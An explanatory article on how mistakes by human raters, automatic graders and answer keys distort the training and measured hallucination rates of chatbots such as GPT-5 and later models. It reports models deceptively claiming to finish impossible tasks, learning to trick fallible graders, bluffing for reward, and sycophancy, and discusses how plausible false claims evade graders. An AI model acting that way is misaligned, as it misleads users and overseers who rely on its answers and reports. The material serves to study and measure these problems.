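Developers can also reward honesty directly. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 safety report that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because success earns a high reward. To counter this, it gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting it could not complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled the web browser or made it return errors. In others, it removed something the user had referred to, such as an image.

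The table shows how often the model's answers were deceptive in tests of this kind, compared with o3, its predecessor.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Web-browsing tool is broken | 61% | 11% |
| Image is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Coding task has an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

These are large improvements, although the tests closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, a separate test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the time, compared with 44% for o3. The habit of admitting failure either carried over only partly to new kinds of question or was harder to apply there.

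OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It scored answers to typical conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052.

Abstaining more often can greatly reduce a model's wrong answers with little loss of correct ones. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller model in the same family, answered 22% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined about half. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined almost none. A test that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini slightly higher. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 out of 100 and o4-mini −51.

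Published error rates have also fallen, with gpt-5-thinking making nearly two-thirds fewer incorrect claims than o3. This is strong evidence that training on imperfect judgements doesn't have to make models less truthful. It doesn't show that raters' mistakes are harmless, because OpenAI took specific steps against the behaviour those mistakes can encourage and changed much else between the two models.

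### What the newer rewards inherit from human labels

A model learns few of the raters' mistakes from tasks that a developer has made impossible, because the developer already knows that certain claims would be false. If the developer has disabled the browser, a claim to have read a web page is false whatever a rater thinks. This method works for only some claims. A developer can remove an image to test whether the model still claims to see it, but can't create a known answer to every question about whether a drug dose is out of date.

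Rewards against sycophancy depend more on human judgement, because someone has to decide when agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader against the majority verdict of three of the researchers, and it matched on 92% of 299 answers. They also found that instructions for an automatic judge can bring sycophancy back. When they trained a small model with judges instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than with judges instructed to play those values down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it.

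A developer could also train a model using a grader that searches the web and rewards accurate claims. OpenAI describes its own web-searching grader as a way to measure errors, not as a training reward. For training, such a grader has a clear advantage over a hurried rater because it can look up every claim and isn't subject to fatigue.

The calculation about bluffing applies to automatic graders too, with the grader's error rates in place of the raters'. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 rejected only 45% of the answers that both doctors had called inaccurate. If a grader with that detection rate rewarded single claims, a false claim would receive an average reward of 0.55, more than an admission of uncertainty worth 0.5. Newer graders may well do better, but the detection rate still has to be high on the claims where the model is likely to bluff.

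Developers may use human labels to train such a grader or write its instructions, and they usually rely on them to decide whether it is good enough. Random mistakes in the labels make the grader look worse than it is. Mistakes that the grader shares with the people who set the gold labels are more dangerous, because comparing the grader with those labels doesn't reveal them, and the grader then rewards the chatbot for repeating them.

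Training can also lower a grader's detection rate even if the grader doesn't change. As a model stops making the errors that the grader catches, the errors that the grader misses make up a larger share of those that remain. Something similar happened in the task-specific test by Wen and colleagues, where the raters' detection rate fell from 59% to 35% on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A developer who tests a grader only on an older model's errors will therefore probably overestimate how many of the new model's errors it catches. A better test has people check the newly trained model's answers with more time and better sources than the raters had.

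## How do raters' mistakes change evaluation results?

A published error rate reflects the model's errors and also the mistakes of whoever counts them. Suppose a share e of a model's claims is false, and let d again be the rater's detection rate and f the rate of false alarms. The measured error rate is then

measured rate = d·e + f(1 − e).

The formula works equally well for an automatic grader. If a grader catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, 1,000 claims would give these results:

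| True error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Measured error rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 43% |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 7.75% | 61% |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | 5.55% | 89% |

The measured rate in the top row is close to the true rate only because the 40 missed errors and 45 false alarms almost cancel out. At a true rate of 1%, about nine in ten flags are false alarms, and the measured rate is more than five times the true rate. If a developer halved a model's true error rate from 10% to 5%, the measured rate would fall by only 26%.

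The detection rate can also differ between models. Suppose a new model makes false claims 10% of the time, as the old one did, but its false claims sound more plausible, so the grader catches only 40% of them instead of 60%. Out of 1,000 claims, the grader then flags 40 false ones and 45 true ones. The measured error rate falls from 10.5% to 8.5%, a 19% improvement, even though the new model is no more accurate. Such a drop in the detection rate is realistic, at least for human raters, whose detection rate fell even further in the task-specific reading test by Wen and colleagues.

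If a grader catches a share d of false claims and wrongly flags a share f of true ones, and both shares are the same for the old and new models, the measured percentage drop in the error rate equals the true percentage drop multiplied by (1 − f/m), where m is the old model's measured error rate. The grader therefore understates progress unless it raises no false alarms, in which case it measures progress correctly. Apart from chance, it can exaggerate progress only if d or f differs between the models.

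False alarms matter even more when a developer scores whole answers. Answers in the Japanese study contained 11.3 claims on average. If false alarms are independent, a grader that wrongly flags 5% of true claims would flag at least one claim in 44% of error-free answers of that length. At a 1% rate, it would flag about 11% of them.

### Correcting a measured rate

Anyone who knows d and f can work backwards from a measured rate m:

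e = (m − f) / (d − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. For a measured rate of 7.75%, the correction gives (0.0775 − 0.05) / (0.6 − 0.05) = 5%, the true rate in the table.

The correction requires values of d and f for the same kind of claims and the same model, and small mistakes in these values greatly change the corrected rate when errors are rare. For example, when the true rate is 1% and the measured rate is 5.55%, a developer who believed that f was 4% when it was actually 5% would get a corrected rate of 2.8%. If the developer believed that f was 6%, the corrected rate would be negative.

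Estimating d and f takes careful human checking, but the cost is modest for a large company. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, checking 2,000 randomly chosen claims would cost $15,000. If 5% of them were false, the sample would contain 1,900 true claims, enough to estimate f to within about one percentage point, but only 100 false ones, enough to estimate d to within about ten points. For a measured rate of 7.75%, that uncertainty in d alone puts the true rate between about 4% and 6%.

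A developer could estimate d better by planting errors, as Huang and colleagues did, but the planted errors would have to be as hard to find as the model's own. Medicine, law and finance would each need a separate sample, since a grader may catch most wrong tax rates but few wrong drug interactions. In every sample, the people who set the gold labels must be more accurate than the grader.

### OpenAI's high-stakes prompts

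When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT in August 2026, it tested them on three sets of prompts:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts;
- conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error;
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which OpenAI calls "high stakes".

A language model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. OpenAI measured the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. The table shows how much lower the new models' error rates were than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, which they replaced.

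| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy on facts | About 30% lower | About 60% lower |
| Flagged by users | About 30% lower | About 60% lower |
| High stakes | More than 60% lower | About 60% lower |

This followed a drop in May, when GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts than the previous Instant model, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged, according to *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim*. If the prompts and the grader stayed the same and the 60% also refers to claims, the two releases together cut false claims on high-stakes prompts by about 81%.

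The formula can help estimate how much of the August result could come from the grader. If the grader's error rates were the same for both models, the true improvement was at least 60%. But if it raised no false alarms and caught 60% of GPT-5.5 Instant's errors but only 40% of Sol's, a true improvement of 40% would look like one of 60%. If the two models were equally accurate, the detection rate would have had to fall from 60% to 24% to produce the August result, which seems unlikely within one release. Sol is therefore very probably more accurate than its predecessor, but the size of the difference is less certain than the published figure suggests.

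Testing on conversations that users flagged can exaggerate a new model's improvement. Errors are partly due to chance, so a model that failed on a prompt once may well succeed the next time. If GPT-5.5 Instant produced many of the flagged answers, a new model with the same overall accuracy would probably do better on those prompts. But Sol improved by about as much on the other two sets, so this effect was probably small.

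Results also depend on which models are compared. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared an earlier version of Sol with GPT-5.5, a model that reasons at length before answering. Sol made only "slightly fewer" factual errors in conversations that users had flagged. This doesn't contradict the August result, because that test compared a different version of Sol with a faster model. But a reader who saw only the 60% figure could easily conclude that Sol was far more accurate than every earlier ChatGPT model.

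OpenAI warns that its August error rates do not represent ordinary use, because it chose prompts on which models are likely to fail. The relative reductions may not hold there either.

### What OpenAI discloses about its grader

The August report's section on hallucinations doesn't mention any human check of the grader, nor does the corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which used the same three sets of prompts in May. The card does report that people agreed with another of its graders, which looks for gender stereotypes. OpenAI published a 75% rate of agreement between people and GPT-5's factuality grader in 2025, but the newer sections don't state whether the grader is still the same. OpenAI may well have checked it internally, but outsiders can't correct the published rates without d and f for each set of prompts.

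The July report hints at how such graders perform on rare errors. OpenAI had Sol write new final answers to past ChatGPT conversations, and a judge model looked for problems in them. OpenAI was not very concerned about an apparent increase in fabricated facts, partly because the judge for that category has "lower precision", meaning that more of its flags are false alarms. Low precision is hard to avoid when errors are rare. If one claim in 1,000 is false, and a judge catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags only 0.1% of true ones, slightly more than half of its flags will still be false alarms.

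In September, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. In conversations flagged by users, Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. The section on hallucinations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only these conversations, so it doesn't show whether errors on medical, legal and financial prompts continued to fall.

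Checking for one known error is a good test, because the grader doesn't have to find the error and should rarely miss it. But users flag only the errors they notice, so a wrong dose that looks plausible to patients would probably never enter a set built from user flags. Some of the flags may also be wrong, since most users are not experts.

Absolute error rates are hard to compare between reports. OpenAI's chart from 2025 put GPT-5 Thinking's false claims at 4.5% and its answers with at least one major error at 4.8%. OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.2 Thinking gave 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model, according to Aigazine. The share of false claims had fallen by three-quarters, while the share of faulty answers had risen by half. The model may have changed between the two tests, but a change in the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error is more likely.

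False alarms count toward the measured rate of 0.8%, so the grader can't have flagged much more than 0.8% of true claims, far below the 5% in the invented example. But the detection rate can't be inferred from this figure. If there were no false alarms and the grader caught 60% of false claims, the actual rate of false claims was 1.3%. If it caught 30%, the actual rate was 2.7%.

GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate of 38.2% on a different test, HalluHard, even with web search. HalluHard has 950 initial questions about court cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, each with two follow-ups, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, so a true claim with a bad citation counts too. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest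 rate, at about 30%. On the research questions, search reduced Claude's share of bad references from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of its claims still had content that the source didn't support. The gap between GPT-5.2 Thinking's rates of 0.8% and 38.2% probably comes much more from the questions and the definition of a hallucination than from mistakes by either grader.

### Does web search make a grader more accurate?

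In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested whether tools help automatic graders choose the better of two answers. They had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long factual answers, then added errors to one answer in each pair by hand so they knew which was better. The grader could use a method based on SAFE to split the answers into facts and check each one on the web.

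| Grader's instructions (model: GPT-4o) | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Write your own answer first, then compare in detail | 78% | 80% |

Search raised accuracy by 18 percentage points with the simple instructions but by only two with the detailed ones. The detailed instructions alone provided most of the gain, without the cost of searching. A developer who compared a searching grader only with one given the simple instructions would greatly overestimate the value of search. GPT-4o is an old model, and current graders probably search more skilfully, but it is still worth comparing the gain from search with the gain from better instructions.

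Three human annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the right answer in 76.8% of the rest. If a coin toss had settled the ties, their accuracy would have been about 72%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that fatigue and lack of time may have affected people more than the graders. The annotators were not experts, so the result doesn't show how well doctors or lawyers would do.

Tools helped much more with difficult programming problems. Without them, the graders chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be because GPT-4 wrote the faulty programs and language models favour text that resembles their own. When the graders could run the code, accuracy rose to about 71% or 72% in two of the comparisons. Running a program gives direct evidence of whether it works, whereas graders still have to interpret what they find on a web page.

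On hard mathematics problems, the tools improved only some graders, and a grader with detailed instructions but no tools beat every grader with tools. On simple programming tasks, where graders were already right more than 97% of the time, tools reduced accuracy by up to nine points. Of the 30 failures the researchers examined from the tool-using grader, it had picked the wrong tool in nine and gave the wrong verdict with or without tools in 18.

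### Tests with fixed answers

Some tests avoid open-ended checking by asking questions with short, fixed answers, so a grader only has to compare the model's answer with the answer key. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models get no web search and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

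One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer key gives 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The grader marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect, and counts "I'm not certain" as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human grading better than three other models, but they don't report how often it agreed.

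The grader can make mistakes even on this simpler task. Its instructions require numbers to match the key to the last significant figure, but one example in them accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the key gives 1.73. Such cases probably have little effect on overall scores, since a model's published scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the test.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Partial answers and admissions of ignorance count as zero. This design follows Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the index. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

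Scores have risen quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best of those 36 models, scored 4.8 in 2025. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and admissions of ignorance. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Two invented models, each with 100 questions, show the difference:

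| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Index | "Hallucination rate" | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 25% |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 25% | 50% |

Model B has half the "hallucination rate" of model A, but its answers are wrong twice as often. A model's rate can even rise when it learns more and correctly answers questions that it used to decline.

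Real models show the same pattern. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 86%. This means it gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining questions, or about 37% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in September, 67%, which together with its index of 43 implies a rate of about 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer.

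In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 4.2% for Carbon, perhaps because Voss confused the two Gemini models or because Artificial Analysis had updated the test. Voss adds that the model in question answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. At a rate of 4.2%, it would have been wrong on no more than about 2% of all questions, so a model can know a great deal and still reliably admit ignorance.

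The test is better suited to comparing how models behave when they don't know something than to estimating the share of false claims in ordinary chatbot answers. Its questions are deliberately hard, the models can't look anything up, and each response contains one fact instead of a dozen. The comparison matters on high-stakes topics because a search may fail.

Anthropic has used a similar score. On 100Q-Hard, its internal set of difficult questions written by people, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. It answered the other 27% incorrectly, so its net score (correct minus incorrect) was about 33. Its "hallucination rate" on the same answers would be 68% by Artificial Analysis's definition.

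### When the answer key is wrong

A grader who checks answers against a fixed key doesn't have to research each claim, but the key itself can contain mistakes. If a share k of its answers is wrong, the grader will mark a model wrong on those questions even when the model is right. The formula still applies, with f = k and d close to 1, so the measured error rate is about e + k(1 − e).

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI had another person answer 1,000 of them, inspected the disagreements and estimated that about 3% of the questions had a faulty answer or some other problem. Faulty keys at that rate raise the measured error rate from 50% to only 51.5% for a model that gets half the questions wrong, but from 3% to 5.9% for a model that gets 3% wrong. About half of the second model's apparent errors are therefore mistakes in the key. In 2025,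 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version from which they had removed duplicates and questions with unreliable answers. Anthropic used this version to test Mythos Preview.

Errors seem to be more common in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions by nearly 1,000 subject experts. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organisers then reviewed a similar set of questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Some of these disagreements may reflect unsettled science rather than mistakes, but both figures are high for an answer key.

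The way people build difficult tests may explain part of this. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, but a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose 3% of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 70% of the others. Keeping only the apparent failures leaves 291 questions with correct keys and all 30 with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys triples to about 9%. Jackson and colleagues also used models' results to make AA-Omniscience difficult enough, which could have had a similar but smaller effect.

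Wrong answer keys lower scores more as models improve. If 20% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows 10% of the answers scores about 8%, while one that knows 90% scores 72%. In April 2025, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) removed errors that the public had reported, along with questions that were easy to answer by searching the web. Models' scores stayed similar, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, perhaps because those models knew few of the answers. On HLE-Verified, a corrected version from 2026, newer models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average than on the original.

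Wrong answer keys that affect all models equally bring their scores closer together without changing their order. If 20% of the keys are wrong, models that answer 90% and 85% of the questions correctly would score 72% and 68%. The order can change when a model makes the same mistakes as the question writers, for example because it was trained on the same outdated textbook they used. That model gets credit for those mistakes, while a more accurate model loses points for its correct answers.
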